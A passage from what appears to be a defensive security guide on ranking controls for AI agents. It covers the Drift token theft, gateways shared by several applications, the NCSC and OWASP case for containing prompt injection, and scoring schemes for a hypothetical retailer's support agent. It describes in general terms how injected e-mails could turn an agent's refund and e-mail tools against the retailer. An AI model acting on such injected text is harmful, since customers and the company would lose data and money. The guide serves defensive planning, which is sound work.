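Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to their other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. These connections used OAuth tokens, which let one program act inside another without a password. In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts for at least ten days. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, and several were security companies.

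The attackers took business contacts and the text of support cases, then searched the text for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud service keys. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 tokens for its own services in the stolen data and replaced them all. The blast radius of a Drift token therefore included any system whose credentials someone had pasted into a support case.

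An injection filter would have made no difference, because the attackers didn't need to fool the chat agent. Several limits on reach could have helped:

- The identity company Okta reported that attackers tried to use a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed, because the account accepted connections only from approved addresses.
- A chat agent for sales enquiries probably doesn't need to read old support cases, so narrower permissions would have kept much of the text out of reach.
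- A limit on bulk exports would have slowed the theft, and an alert on unusual exports might have ended it sooner.
- Removing passwords and keys from support tickets would have prevented the stolen text from opening other systems.

Only the first of these comes from an organisation that saw the control work, and that organisation, Okta, sells identity products. The others are inferences from how the theft happened. Shorter token lifetimes would have helped less than one might expect, because the attackers had broken into Drift's own cloud environment and might have been able to collect new tokens as the old ones expired. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the access on 20 August by revoking all the tokens, which also cut off customers' own connections.

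### Components that many systems share

Drift had such a large blast radius because it held credentials for hundreds of companies. A company can create a smaller version of this problem by running a gateway such as LiteLLM, which typically holds keys for several applications. A break-in at the gateway can spread to all of them, even if each application is secure. Google's researchers reported credential thefts involving LiteLLM in 2026.

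Suppose the retailer uses one gateway for its support agent, a marketing tool and a program that forecasts demand. The gateway's blast radius then includes everything that all three sets of keys can reach. The retailer could give each application a separate key with its own permissions and spending limit, or run the support agent through its own gateway. Removing the gateway might be a mistake, because it is also a convenient place to enforce rate limits and keep logs. But the retailer should patch it before any of the applications behind it.

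Damage can also spread through shared information and suppliers. Thapa and colleagues imagine an assistant for an electricity grid that recommends an unsafe switching action because an attacker has corrupted one of its sources. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which delays containment. Thapa and colleagues also warn that shared AI suppliers can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. Hugging Face, from which many organisations download their models, suffered a breach in July 2026.

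### The case for putting containment first

Many security specialists now argue that for language models, limiting the damage from successful attacks (containment) should take priority over preventing attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published one of the clearest versions of this argument in December 2025.

David C, its author, suggests treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program with higher privileges than their own into acting for them. Developers can normally fix such a program, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". A successful injection could therefore do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. For the retailer, this means asking what a stranger could do with the record query, the e-mail tool and the refund function.

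David C still recommends techniques that make prompt injection harder, but he warns against products that claim to stop it. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after containment, he thinks it may not be a good use for a language model. He worries that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without defending them. It took a decade of breaches before better defaults became common.

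OWASP, the security community behind AIVSS, has moved in the same direction with a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, released on 3 August (OWASP, 2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes its advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build a system in which nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says security must assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and must put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

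Some summaries go further than these statements. Citadelo writes that prevention moves "lower on the priority list", but the Top 10 ranks risks, not controls, and prompt injection is still first. The clearest statement about priorities reported in the press is in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. According to the magazine, OWASP considers it most effective to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. This puts containment first for prompt injection but leaves room for filters.

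The data behind the new edition are less decisive. Practitioners' votes made up three quarters of each risk's weight, and 6,639 classified incidents made up the rest. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but the incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams work so hard to prevent injection that few successful attacks become public. If so, prevention is working rather well, which weakens the case for spending less on it.

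The count of prompt injections may be low simply because the incidents came largely from public vulnerability databases. Prompt injection often has no CVE, so many cases would never have appeared there. We can't tell from the count whether injection is rare because defences are good, rare because attackers prefer other methods, or common but unrecorded.

The incidents give better support for containment against failures that need no attacker. Misinformation, OWASP's category for wrong but believable output, ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. If the support agent misreads the returns policy and tries to refund $5,000 for a $50 kettle, an injection filter has nothing to detect, but a refund ceiling would still block the payment. However, containment can't do much about a wrong answer that only misleads the customer.

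### When prevention is worth as much

Cutting the likelihood of a compromise by 90% reduces expected loss by the same amount as cutting the harm by 90%, so neither approach has an advantage on that measure. The strongest reason to favour containment is probably that a team can work out its effect largely from the design, as with the narrower account.

Persistent attackers also reduce the value of a filter when one success is enough to take the whole database. Suppose one hostile e-mail in 20 succeeds without a filter, and a filter stops nine in ten of those. For a single e-mail, the filter cuts the chance of success from 5% to 0.5%, a 90% reduction. For an attacker who sends 100 e-mails, it cuts the chance of at least one success from 99.4% to 39.4%, a reduction of only about 60%, if the attempts are independent.

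Prevention matters more when the harm is hard to limit. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* also finds filters inadequate, but lists containment as one of three promising approaches. The other two are meant to make the model treat trusted instructions differently from outside text.

### Objections to relying on containment

The most serious objection is that useful agents need broad access. For example, an assistant must be able to read all of a company's e-mails to answer questions about them. Restricting an agent until it can do almost nothing makes it safe mainly because people then have little reason to use it.

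This objection is weaker than it looks for the support agent. The agent needs access to every customer's record over the course of a year, but only to a few at a time, so the open-ticket limit barely hinders its work. An agent that looks for patterns in last year's returns does need all 200,000 records at once. The retailer could remove names and addresses from those records, or prevent the agent from reading outside text and sending messages. If neither is possible, containment would do little to limit the damage, and the retailer has to rely on prevention or decide, as David C suggests, that the task doesn't suit a language model.

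Approvals are another weak point, because people stop reading what they approve. In the electricity-grid scenario, the operator is tired of alerts, short of time and inclined to trust the system, and accepts the dangerous recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. If a retailer asked staff to approve 500 refunds a day at a minute each, the work would take more than eight hours and the refunds would probably get very little scrutiny. If staff approved only refunds over $200, they might see ten a day and could check them properly.

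An attacker who learned of that threshold would ask for $199. Human approval therefore catches some attacks and misses others, so a fixed limit should back it up, such as a maximum total per customer per month.

Small losses can add up. Even with a ceiling of $100 per refund, 1,000 fraudulent e-mails could cost $100,000. A daily limit of $2,000 on all refunds would spread that loss over 50 days, which should be enough time for somebody to notice. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Small leaks of information can also lead to larger ones. Invicti notes that an attacker who learns an agent's tools and hidden instructions can write more precise injections.

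Even a small leak has costs that don't depend on its size. The retailer may have to investigate, tell the affected customers and report to a regulator, whether it lost 40 records or 40,000. Suppose this costs $20,000 each time. Ten leaks of 40 records a year then cost $202,000, of which the records account for $2,000. Even after containment has made each leak small, a filter that halves the number of leaks saves $101,000 a year, but a team that measured only the blast radius would value it at $1,000.

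## Controls that other controls depend on

The first four criteria credit a control with the harm it prevents. A list of the retailer's AI agents prevents none, because an entry on a list doesn't stop anyone from breaking into an agent. But the retailer can't narrow the credentials of an agent that nobody knows exists. An inventory is therefore a foundational control, meaning one that others need in order to work, and the fifth criterion gives it credit for what it makes possible. (NIST's newer AI guidance uses "foundational" differently, for its third priority level.)

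### What depends on what

An AI deployment has five main foundations: an inventory of agents with their tools and data sources, a named owner for each agent, a separate identity for each agent, a classification of data by sensitivity, and logs of what each agent does. Four groups of controls depend on them.

| Control | What it needs | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped access | Inventory, owner, identity, data classification | Unlisted agents keep broad access, and nobody knows how much the others need |
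| Anomaly detection | Inventory, identity, logs | Staff can't tell which agent acted, or whether its behaviour was normal |
| Revocation | Inventory, owner, identity | Cancelling a shared credential stops every program that uses it |
| Incident response | All five | The retailer can't tell which records an attacker read or which customers to inform |

Suppose the retailer's support agent, marketing tool and forecasting program share a database credential, and somebody uses it at 3 a.m. to download 5,000 customer records. The log records only the credential, so it doesn't show which program to investigate. Revoking the credential would stop all three, so the person on duty will probably wait until a manager is available. If each program had its own identity, the log would show which one was involved, and the person on duty could cut off only that program.

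Revoking credentials also requires knowing which ones are at risk. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare could replace its exposed tokens because it had found them in the stolen data.

### Measuring what a foundation is worth

A team can estimate the value of a foundational control by asking how much worse the other controls would work without it:

*foundational value = direct value + sum over all dependent controls of (value of the dependent control × share lost without this one)*

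In the next example, which uses invented numbers, the inventory and the separate identities have no direct value. Each control's value assumes that the controls above it are already in place, so the four values can be added.

| Dependent control | Value per year | Lost without the inventory | Lost without separate identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped access | $100,000 | 40%, or $40,000 | 80%, or $80,000 |
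| Anomaly detection | $40,000 | 50%, or $20,000 | 50%, or $20,000 |
| Revocation | $30,000 | 50%, or $15,000 | 70%, or $21,000 |
| Incident response | $30,000 | 20%, or $6,000 | 30%, or $9,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $81,000 | $130,000 |

The inventory is worth $81,000 a year on this measure. That would put it ahead of the injection filter, which was worth $55,000 in the expected-loss example, even though the inventory doesn't stop attacks.

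But the values of foundational controls can't be added together. The inventory and the identities come to $211,000, more than the $200,000 that all four dependent controls are worth. Narrowing an unlisted agent's access requires both finding the agent and giving it its own account, so the same loss is counted in both columns. Adding the dependent controls would give $411,000, although the whole programme prevents only $200,000 of harm a year. To decide whether the programme is worth its cost, the retailer should compare the total cost of all six controls with the $200,000.

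The totals don't fully determine the order of work either. The identities have the higher value, but the retailer can't give an identity to an agent it hasn't found, so at least a rough inventory must come first. Foundational work should be ordered by its dependencies, and the measure is best for comparing that work with other work, such as installing a filter.

The retailer should also credit a foundational control only for the controls that the retailer intends to install. If nobody has time to look at alerts, the $20,000 for anomaly detection should be removed from both columns.

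The percentages are guesses, but the retailer can check some of them. The non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) scores a device inventory by the share of detected devices it lists. The retailer could do the same for agents in one department. If a careful search finds ten agents and the existing list has six of them, the list is at most 60% complete, since the search may have missed some too. The missing 40% is a first estimate of how much of its effect scoped access would lose. The estimate should be higher if the unlisted agents have unusually broad access.

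### Official schemes that reflect dependency

At least three official schemes prioritise controls partly by whether other controls depend on them. NIST used to give every control in SP 800-53 a priority code. In the previous edition, *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, organisations were to implement P1 controls first, then P2, then P3. P0 marked controls that were in none of the starter baselines. The sequence was meant to help ensure that organisations first implemented the controls "upon which other controls depend".

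NIST intended the priority codes only for deciding the order in which to implement controls, not for choosing which controls to implement. Finishing the P1 controls didn't imply any defined level of protection. The scheme was therefore meant for organisations that would eventually implement their whole security plan. A team that stopped after P1, believing it had done the most important controls, would have misunderstood the codes.

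The codes were also too coarse to show much about dependency. Of the 170 controls with a code from P1 to P3, 122 were P1. Inventory and least privilege were both P1, so their codes didn't show that one might need the other. Emergency lighting was also P1. NIST reassessed the codes from time to time to balance the workload, so they didn't reflect dependency alone. It dropped them in the next edition, and *Markup Version of Special Publication 800-53 Revision 5, Initial Public Draft* lists their removal among the changes without giving a reason.

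The US Department of Defense (DoD) uses points instead. It scores contractors on NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Under the method in DoD (2020), a contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it hasn't met:

- 5 points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the information
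- 3 points if the effect on security is specific and confined
- 1 point if the effect is limited or indirect

The lowest possible score is −203. The regulations for the department's contractor certification scheme now include the same scoring, in eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*.

This method assumes that the gaps that would do the most harm should come first, and a gap can be harmful because other controls depend on the missing one. DoD distinguishes "basic" requirements from "derived" ones, and considers the derived ones ineffective if the basic ones are missing. Of the basic requirements that carry points, 23 carry a deduction of 5, 7 a deduction of 3, and none a deduction of 1. But 19 derived requirements also carry a deduction of 5, including control of removable media such as USB sticks, where a gap could let someone remove large amounts of data. A 5-point deduction can therefore mean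 either that other controls depend on the missing one or that the gap gives an attacker a direct route.

The points also understate how much can depend on one requirement. DoD gives the example of limiting access to authorised users, without which all the other access-control requirements are ineffective. A contractor that failed only this requirement would still score 105 out of 110. It would keep the 49 points for the other 21 access-control requirements, even though by DoD's reasoning they would achieve almost nothing. This method avoids counting one failure many times, but it can make a serious failure look minor.

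DoD is much stricter about the system security plan, which describes a contractor's systems, their boundaries and their connections to other systems, and so is close to an inventory. A contractor without a plan gets no score, because the assessors have nothing to assess. This is probably the clearest case of dependency in any of the schemes.

CIS divides its list of recommended security measures, the CIS Controls, into smaller safeguards and assigns these to three Implementation Groups. According to *CIS Control 1 Explained*, a guide by the security vendor IONIX, organisations choose their group by assessing themselves. Every organisation starts with Group 1, and the other two groups add to it, so organisations can stop at different points. CIS (2025) describes the Controls as the "most fundamental and valuable actions" and judges value by how well an action helps against actual attacks,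 so dependency isn't the only reason for a safeguard's place.

The safeguards for device inventories show how this works:

| Safeguard | First group that includes it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a detailed inventory of devices | 1 | Nothing |
| Deal with unauthorised devices every week | 1 | The inventory |
| Scan the network for devices every day | 2 | A process for secure configuration |
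| Discover devices passively from network traffic | 3 | Secure network configuration and network diagrams |

CIS builds even the inventory in stages, and the later stages depend on other controls. This is sensible because a company needs an inventory to configure its systems securely, but also needs securely configured tools to keep a good inventory. It can avoid this common circular problem by starting with a list that staff maintain by hand.

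In the assessment guide for an earlier version of the Controls, CIS defines a dependency as something an assessor needs to measure a safeguard, so a safeguard may work even when a dependency is missing. For example, daily scans might still find unknown devices in a company with no formal configuration process. The dependencies are a good source of ideas for the retailer's own diagram, but they don't show how much protection it would lose if a control failed.

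### What is foundational for AI

CIS, NIST and the DoD designed these schemes for ordinary IT, and an ordinary inventory can miss an agent. The CIS inventory records details like a device's network address, machine name, owner and department. It would include the server that runs the support agent, but not necessarily the agent itself. For each agent, the retailer also needs to record the model and its version, the tools, data sources and credential it uses, and the people or programs it acts for.

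DoD (2025), a guide to tailoring security controls for AI systems, recommends deciding as soon as possible which types of information a system will handle and what will happen to that information over its life, because later steps depend on these decisions. For the support agent, the retailer should decide that home addresses are sensitive before it decides which tools can read them. It should also review that decision when the agent starts producing new kinds of output.

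The guide also allows a model to inherit controls from the infrastructure that runs it. The infrastructure needs its own authorisation to operate, but the model only needs a security assessment, which becomes part of the infrastructure's file. CIS's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* calls the model the foundation instead. The DoD's approach seems more useful for a retailer that rents its model, because the retailer can control the accounts, logs and network connections around the model but has little influence over its training.

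The guide doesn't rank individual controls. Its list for the development phase alone has well over 100 entries, and DoD leaves the choice to the people responsible for each system. Inventory and logging appear alongside limits on failed logins.

One entry in the list suggests that priorities should change for AI. Service identification and authentication, which lets programs prove their identity to each other, had the code P0 in NIST's older edition. An organisation that followed those codes would have left it out unless its own risk assessment called for it. The DoD now includes it for AI infrastructure. This makes sense because an agent that frequently calls other programs needs to identify itself reliably.

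SC Media, a trade publication, recommends managing agents like privileged service accounts, with additional controls on delegation (when a person or another agent passes on some of its authority), scope and revocation. It also warns that unmanaged agents accumulate excessive access because they aren't subject to the usual reviews. It gives no figures, but the finance agent that kept its permissions after its creator left shows how this could happen.

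It is better to give an agent its own identity, and record separately whose request it is carrying out, than to let it use an employee's login. Many companies will be tempted to share a login because this is quick to set up, but the logs then don't show whether the agent or the employee took an action, and revoking the agent's access locks the employee out. If a support agent passes a task to a second agent, the second agent's log should still identify the customer who made the request.

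Monitoring also depends on knowing which connections are normal. An agent that queries several systems in quick succession can look like an intruder. DoD requires a written agreement for each connection to an outside system, partly so that defenders don't mistake the AI system's activity for an attack. A retailer probably doesn't need a formal agreement between its own departments, but the people who watch the alerts should have a list of the support agent's expected connections.

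### When groundwork delays urgent fixes

The main danger of this criterion is that almost any work can be called foundational. A team can spend a year on inventories, policies and data labels and still leave an attacker able to make the support agent read every customer's record. NIST's codes show the same problem, since one of them applies to 122 of 170 controls and so does little to set priorities.

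Suppose the retailer completes its inventory before narrowing the support agent's account, and the inventory takes six months. In the expected-loss example, the narrower account was worth $102,000 a year, so the delay costs about $51,000. Most of that delay is unnecessary, because the retailer already knows about the support agent and finding other agents won't make this account easier to narrow.

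The solution is to do only the groundwork that the next urgent control needs. To narrow this account's access, the retailer has to know what the agent's tools do, which records the agent needs, which credential it uses and who can approve the change. If other programs share the credential, the agent also needs its own. This work might take two or three days and is as urgent as narrowing the account's access. The rest of the inventory is less urgent.

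The official schemes allow foundational controls to be only partly in place. CIS starts with a simple list and adds scanning tools later. The DoD's scoring deducts 3 points instead of 5 if a contractor has introduced multi-factor authentication for remote and privileged users but not yet for everyone else. According to the eCFR, this is because remote and privileged users are few and more critical. The DoD also lets an AI system with gaps in its security evidence run under a limited authorisation, as long as a plan records what is missing.

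When somebody calls a project foundational, the team should ask which control depends on it, when that control is due, and how much less useful that control would be without the project. Some urgent controls need very little groundwork. For example, a team can set a refund ceiling without an inventory of agents, and in an emergency, staff can revoke a shared credential if they accept that several programs will stop working.

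However, building foundations only on demand overlooks agents that nobody knows about, even if one of them is the most dangerous in the company. The retailer should therefore also spend a fixed period, perhaps a week, on a rough search for such agents. It could check the keys on its gateway, recent logins by programs, and invoices from AI vendors. The search will miss some agents, but a deadline keeps it from turning into the six-month inventory.

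Logging also has to start before anyone needs it, because the retailer can't go back and record what an agent did last week. It should log the support agent's tool calls now, even if it can't afford anomaly detection until next year. Recording everything could become expensive, and DoD warns that attackers can drive up the cost of monitoring an AI system. But even a basic record of which customer files the agent opened could be valuable after a leak. If the log shows that an attacker reached 40 of the 200,000 customer records, the retailer can inform those 40 customers, whereas without a log it might have to assume that the attacker read every record.

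## Combining the criteria into four tiers

A control can score well on one of the five criteria and badly on another. For example, an inventory of agents gets full marks for the controls that depend on it, but none for the attack paths it blocks. The retailer can give each control only one place in its plan, so it has to combine the five scores into a single tier, which records how soon the control must be in place.

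### What each tier means

Labels such as "high" are easy to argue over because they don't specify an action. Tiers are more useful if the team defines them by the consequences of delaying a control.

| Tier | What a delay would mean | What the retailer does in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The system runs with a risk that managers have refused to accept | Keeps the system, or the function that causes the risk, switched off |
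| High | A serious gap stays open, but managers can accept it briefly | Adds a temporary safeguard, and a named manager accepts the risk until a fixed date |
| Medium | A moderate gap stays open, or other controls partly cover a serious one | Installs the control with the next planned change |
| Defence improvement | No serious gap stays open | Installs the control when there is time |

The critical tier needs the most discipline. A control belongs there only if managers would delay Monday's launch of the support agent until the control was ready. The retailer doesn't always have to stop the whole agent, though. If it can't yet limit which customer records the agent opens, it could remove the agent's ability to query records and let it answer only general questions about returns.

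Tier names and deadlines vary between organisations. A "high" tier might allow a week at a bank and a month at a small retailer. OpenGov Asia lists five ratings in Australia's national scheme, from "essential" to "limited". The Queensland Government considers the national maturity model inflexible, so its *Essential Eight guideline* departs from it. A team should therefore check how long a delay a supplier's tier allows before copying that tier into its own list.

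### Scores for the support agent

Suppose the retailer scores eight controls from 0 to 3 on each criterion. It should first write down what each number means, because people are inconsistent even with an established scale. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) asked people who rate software flaws to rate some of the same flaws again nine months later, and 68% gave different severity ratings. In the main study, 30% had never read the scale's documentation, so a short definition on the scoring sheet itself is more likely to be useful.

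| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | No real effect | Removes a little | Removes about half | Removes most |
| Crown jewels | Little or no connection | Helps indirectly or as a backup | Directly guards a lesser jewel | Directly guards a top jewel |
| Attack paths | No effect | Makes some less likely | Blocks some | Blocks all known paths to a jewel |
| Blast radius | No real effect | Reduces it a little | Limits one kind of damage | Leaves only a small fraction |
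| Foundation | Nothing needs it | Another control works better with it | One other control needs it | Several controls need it |

The scores below are invented. They assume that the fixed ceiling on refunds is already in place, that the retailer now counts refund fraud as a critical risk, and that none of the eight controls exists yet. Per-customer access is the open-ticket limit from the four-path example, and short-lived tokens are the bound tokens from the same example. System-prompt hardening means rewording the agent's standing instructions to make them harder to override.

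| Control | Risk | Jewels | Paths | Blast radius | Foundation | Total | Tier by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-customer access | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12 | Critical |
| Short-lived tokens | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 | Critical |
| Outbound allowlist | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 | Critical |
| Refund approval | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | High |
| Logging of tool calls | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | High |
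| Input filter | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Medium |
| Inventory | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Medium |
| System-prompt hardening | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Defence improvement |

The retailer's tiers start at 10 points for critical, 6 for high and 4 for medium. Five of the eight controls score exactly 10, 6 or 4, so losing one point would move any of them down a tier. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* raises the same problem with CVSS. The designers of CVSS meant a score to be accurate to within half a point, so CERT/CC reckons an 8.9 is about 60% high and 40% critical, although critical officially starts at 9.0.

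For controls near a boundary, the team should go back to the tier definitions and ask what could happen if the control were delayed. The allowlist is the hardest case because per-customer access blocks all the known paths to a bulk export by itself, so the agent is arguably safe to run without an allowlist. Keeping the allowlist in the critical tier still seems right, at least until the retailer has tested the access limit thoroughly. A bug in the code that limits access could expose every customer record at once, a leak would be irreversible, and the allowlist would still block some of the ways out.

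### Three ways to combine the scores

The table uses the simplest form of a weighted sum, in which every weight is 1:

*total = (weight of risk × risk score) + (weight of jewels × jewels score) + … + (weight of foundation × foundation score)*

When scores are added together, good scores on some criteria can make up for bad ones on others. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for UK civil servants choosing between options with several objectives, warns about this effect. Adding scores also means that one very high score may not be enough to put a control in a high tier. Suppose the retailer starts selling food and the agent sometimes gives customers wrong information about allergens. A rule that passes every allergy question to staff would remove most of this risk, so it scores 3 for critical risk. It doesn't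 block attacks or protect a crown jewel, so it might well score 0 on everything else. Its total of 3 would make it a defence improvement, even though a sensible retailer would not run the agent without it.

Another method is to put the criteria in a strict order. The team ranks the controls by critical risk, then breaks ties by crown jewels, then by attack paths, and so on. This avoids arithmetic and is easy to explain, but the later criteria rarely affect the ranking. In the retailer's table, the first four criteria settle every tie, so the foundation scores have no effect. The inventory comes last, behind system-prompt hardening. If the retailer puts foundation first instead, logging and the inventory take the top two places and per-customer access falls to fourth.

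A gate puts a control in the critical tier if the control reaches a set score on one criterion, whatever its other scores. The payment card industry has used this approach for software vulnerabilities. According to the *User Guide* from FIRST, the body that maintains CVSS, merchants who process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more.

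The retailer could rate a control critical if it scores 3 for either critical risk or blast radius. These two criteria relate most closely to the harm that would make managers refuse to run the agent. The next table compares this gate with the other two methods.

| Control | Place by sum | Place by strict order | Critical by gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-customer access | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Short-lived tokens | 2 | 3 | Yes |
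| Outbound allowlist | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Refund approval | Joint 4 | 4 | No |
| Logging of tool calls | Joint 4 | 6 | No |
| Input filter | Joint 6 | 5 | No |
| Inventory | Joint 6 | 8 | No |
| System-prompt hardening | 8 | 7 | No |

The gate would also make the allergy rule critical. The main weakness of gates is that a team can easily set too many. If a 3 on any criterion were enough, five of the eight controls would be critical, including an inventory of the whole company. People who want their control at the top also have a strong reason to claim a 3, so someone else should check those scores. A gate also can't rank the controls that fail it.

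The retailer can use the gate to fill the critical tier and the sum to roughly sort the rest. A strict order is harder to recommend because it lets a tiny advantage on the first criterion outweigh any advantage on the others.

### Problems with adding scores

The first four criteria overlap, so the sum can count much the same benefit up to four times, as it does for per-customer access. It also gives prevented harm four fifths of the weight and foundation one fifth, although nobody chose that split.

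Splitting one benefit into several columns can affect the ranking as much as setting the weights openly. Suppose the retailer treats the first four criteria as one, uses the highest of the four scores, and adds the foundation score. Short-lived tokens, logging and the inventory would then tie for first with 4 points each, and per-customer access would get only 3. This ranking isn't obviously better, because it gives foundation half the weight.

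*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the UK Treasury's appraisal rules, recommends criteria that don't influence one another. It also advises against dropping a criterion just because its scores are correlated with another's, unless one clearly causes the other. Blast radius and risk are clearly causally linked, but the retailer still has a reason to consider both, because a rare loss that would close the company can have a low expected cost per year and a very large blast radius. The team can check for double counting by imagining two controls that differ only in their blast radius scores. If the team prefers one only because it lowers expected losses, the risk score already includes that advantage.

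Another problem is that the scores are ordinal, as in a risk matrix, so the step from 2 to 3 may be worth less than the step from 0 to 1. Jack Jones, who created the FAIR method for estimating cyber risk in financial terms, accepts ordinal ratings but objects to multiplying them or doing most other mathematics with them (FAIR Institute, *Jack Jones on the Problem with “Risk Scores”*).

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes a principle from Stevens, who distinguished ordinal scales from other kinds. He argued that we should use only results that stay the same when we switch between equally legitimate ways of assigning numbers. For an ordinal scale, any set of numbers in the right order is legitimate. The retailer could therefore replace 0, 1, 2 and 3 with 0, 1, 2 and 6, and see what happens:

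| Control | Total with 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total with 0, 1, 2, 6 | Total with 0, 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-customer access | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Short-lived tokens | 11 | 17 | 26 |
| Outbound allowlist | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| Refund approval | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Logging of tool calls | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Input filter | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Inventory | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| System-prompt hardening | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The order of the middle controls isn't reliable. The inventory ranks above refund approval with one set of numbers and below the filter with another. The same three controls are on top every time, however. Sorted from highest to lowest, the allowlist's scores are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 0, while logging's are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The allowlist is equal or better in every position, so logging can't overtake it, whatever numbers the levels have. The same is true of the other four controls below the allowlist. Although their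 totals mean little, the top three therefore pass Stevens's test if all criteria count equally.

A team can also choose weights to get the answer it wants. Somebody who wants money for the inventory could give foundation a weight of 4, which would put the inventory at 13 points and per-customer access at 12. Small, well-meant changes can also reverse a close result. In an invented example in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, the four criteria have weights of 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, and option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. With weights of 20%, 60%, 10% and 10%, C wins by 83 to 82.5.

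The best protection is to have people who don't own any of the controls agree on the weights before anyone sees the scores. The Government Analysis Function's guide recommends basing weights on "swings", meaning how much it matters to go from the worst level to the best on each criterion. It rejects weights based only on how important a criterion sounds. The retailer would ask whether removing most of a critical risk is worth more than installing something that several other controls need. That is harder to answer than whether "risk" is more important than "foundation", but the answer is much more useful as a weight.

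The Treasury's rules for public spending don't allow simple scoring and weighting, because of its "lack of transparency and objectivity". They allow more careful multi-criteria methods only for narrowing down a long list, and then require a cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. The retailer's 0-to-3 table is close to what these rules reject. It is good enough for sorting eight controls into four groups in an afternoon, but a choice between two expensive controls calls for an estimate in money, such as the expected-loss estimates.

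### Letting prerequisites inherit a tier

The sum puts the inventory in the medium tier, although the top two controls depend on it. The retailer can't narrow the agent's access or replace its credential until it knows which records, tools and credential the agent uses. If it followed the table literally, it would try to build both critical controls while leaving the inventory until the next planned change.

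The retailer can correct this with a simple rule:

*final tier of a control = the highest of its own tier and the final tiers of all controls that need it*

The inventory therefore moves from medium to critical, and it comes before the controls that depend on it. The rule also applies to a prerequisite's own prerequisites. If the retailer can't complete the agent's inventory entry without somebody who understands the agent, naming an owner becomes critical too. If two controls depend on each other, they get the same tier, and the team starts with a rough version of one of them.

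Only the part of the inventory that the critical controls need should inherit their tier. The retailer should split it into a critical entry for the support agent and a list of all its other agents, which stays at medium.

One control "needs" another only if it would not work without it. Logging helps staff check that the per-customer access limit is working, but the limit would still work without logging, so logging stays in the high tier. If every helpful control inherited the tier of the control it helps, almost everything would become critical, much as most controls ended up in the top class of NIST's old priority codes.

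Inheritance works better than raising the weight of foundation because it takes into account which controls need the groundwork and how urgent those controls are. A higher weight affects every foundational control equally. The inventory has 3 points for foundation and 1 from the other criteria, so foundation would need a weight of 3 for the inventory to reach 10 points and become critical. That weight would also make logging critical, with 12 points, though no critical control needs logging.

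### Testing the weights

Nobody can prove that equal weights are right, so the retailer should check whether other reasonable weights would change its decisions. It could first double the weight of foundation, then return it to 1 and double the weight of blast radius.

| Control | Equal weights | Foundation doubled | Blast radius doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-customer access | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Short-lived tokens | 11 | 12 | 14 |
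| Outbound allowlist | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Refund approval | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Logging of tool calls | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Input filter | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Inventory | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| System-prompt hardening | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The same three controls stay on top in both cases, and dropping any one of the five criteria doesn't change them either. The tiers are a little less stable. Doubling one weight raises the highest possible total from 15 to 18, so a strict team might raise the boundary for critical from 10 to 12. The allowlist would then drop to high if foundation is the criterion with double weight. This is another reason to use the gate for the critical tier.

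The top three are stable mainly because some controls are at least as good as others on every criterion. Per-customer access matches or beats the allowlist on all five criteria. The same is true of the allowlist compared with refund approval, refund approval compared with the filter, and the filter compared with system-prompt hardening. Reversing that order would require giving a criterion a negative weight, so a manager who wants the filter ahead of refund approval has to dispute the scores.

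The weights matter mostly for logging and the inventory, because both get at least half of their points from foundation. Logging overtakes the allowlist if foundation's weight is above about 2.3. The team can therefore discuss only whether foundation should count more than twice as much as each of the other criteria, instead of debating all five weights. With the inheritance rule in place, there is little reason to weight foundation that heavily.

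The team should also test the scores, starting with those that two people rated differently. With equal weights, the allowlist is third, four points ahead of the next control, so it could lose three points and keep its place. But testing the scores and weights cannot show whether a useful control is missing from the list.

### Cost and effort

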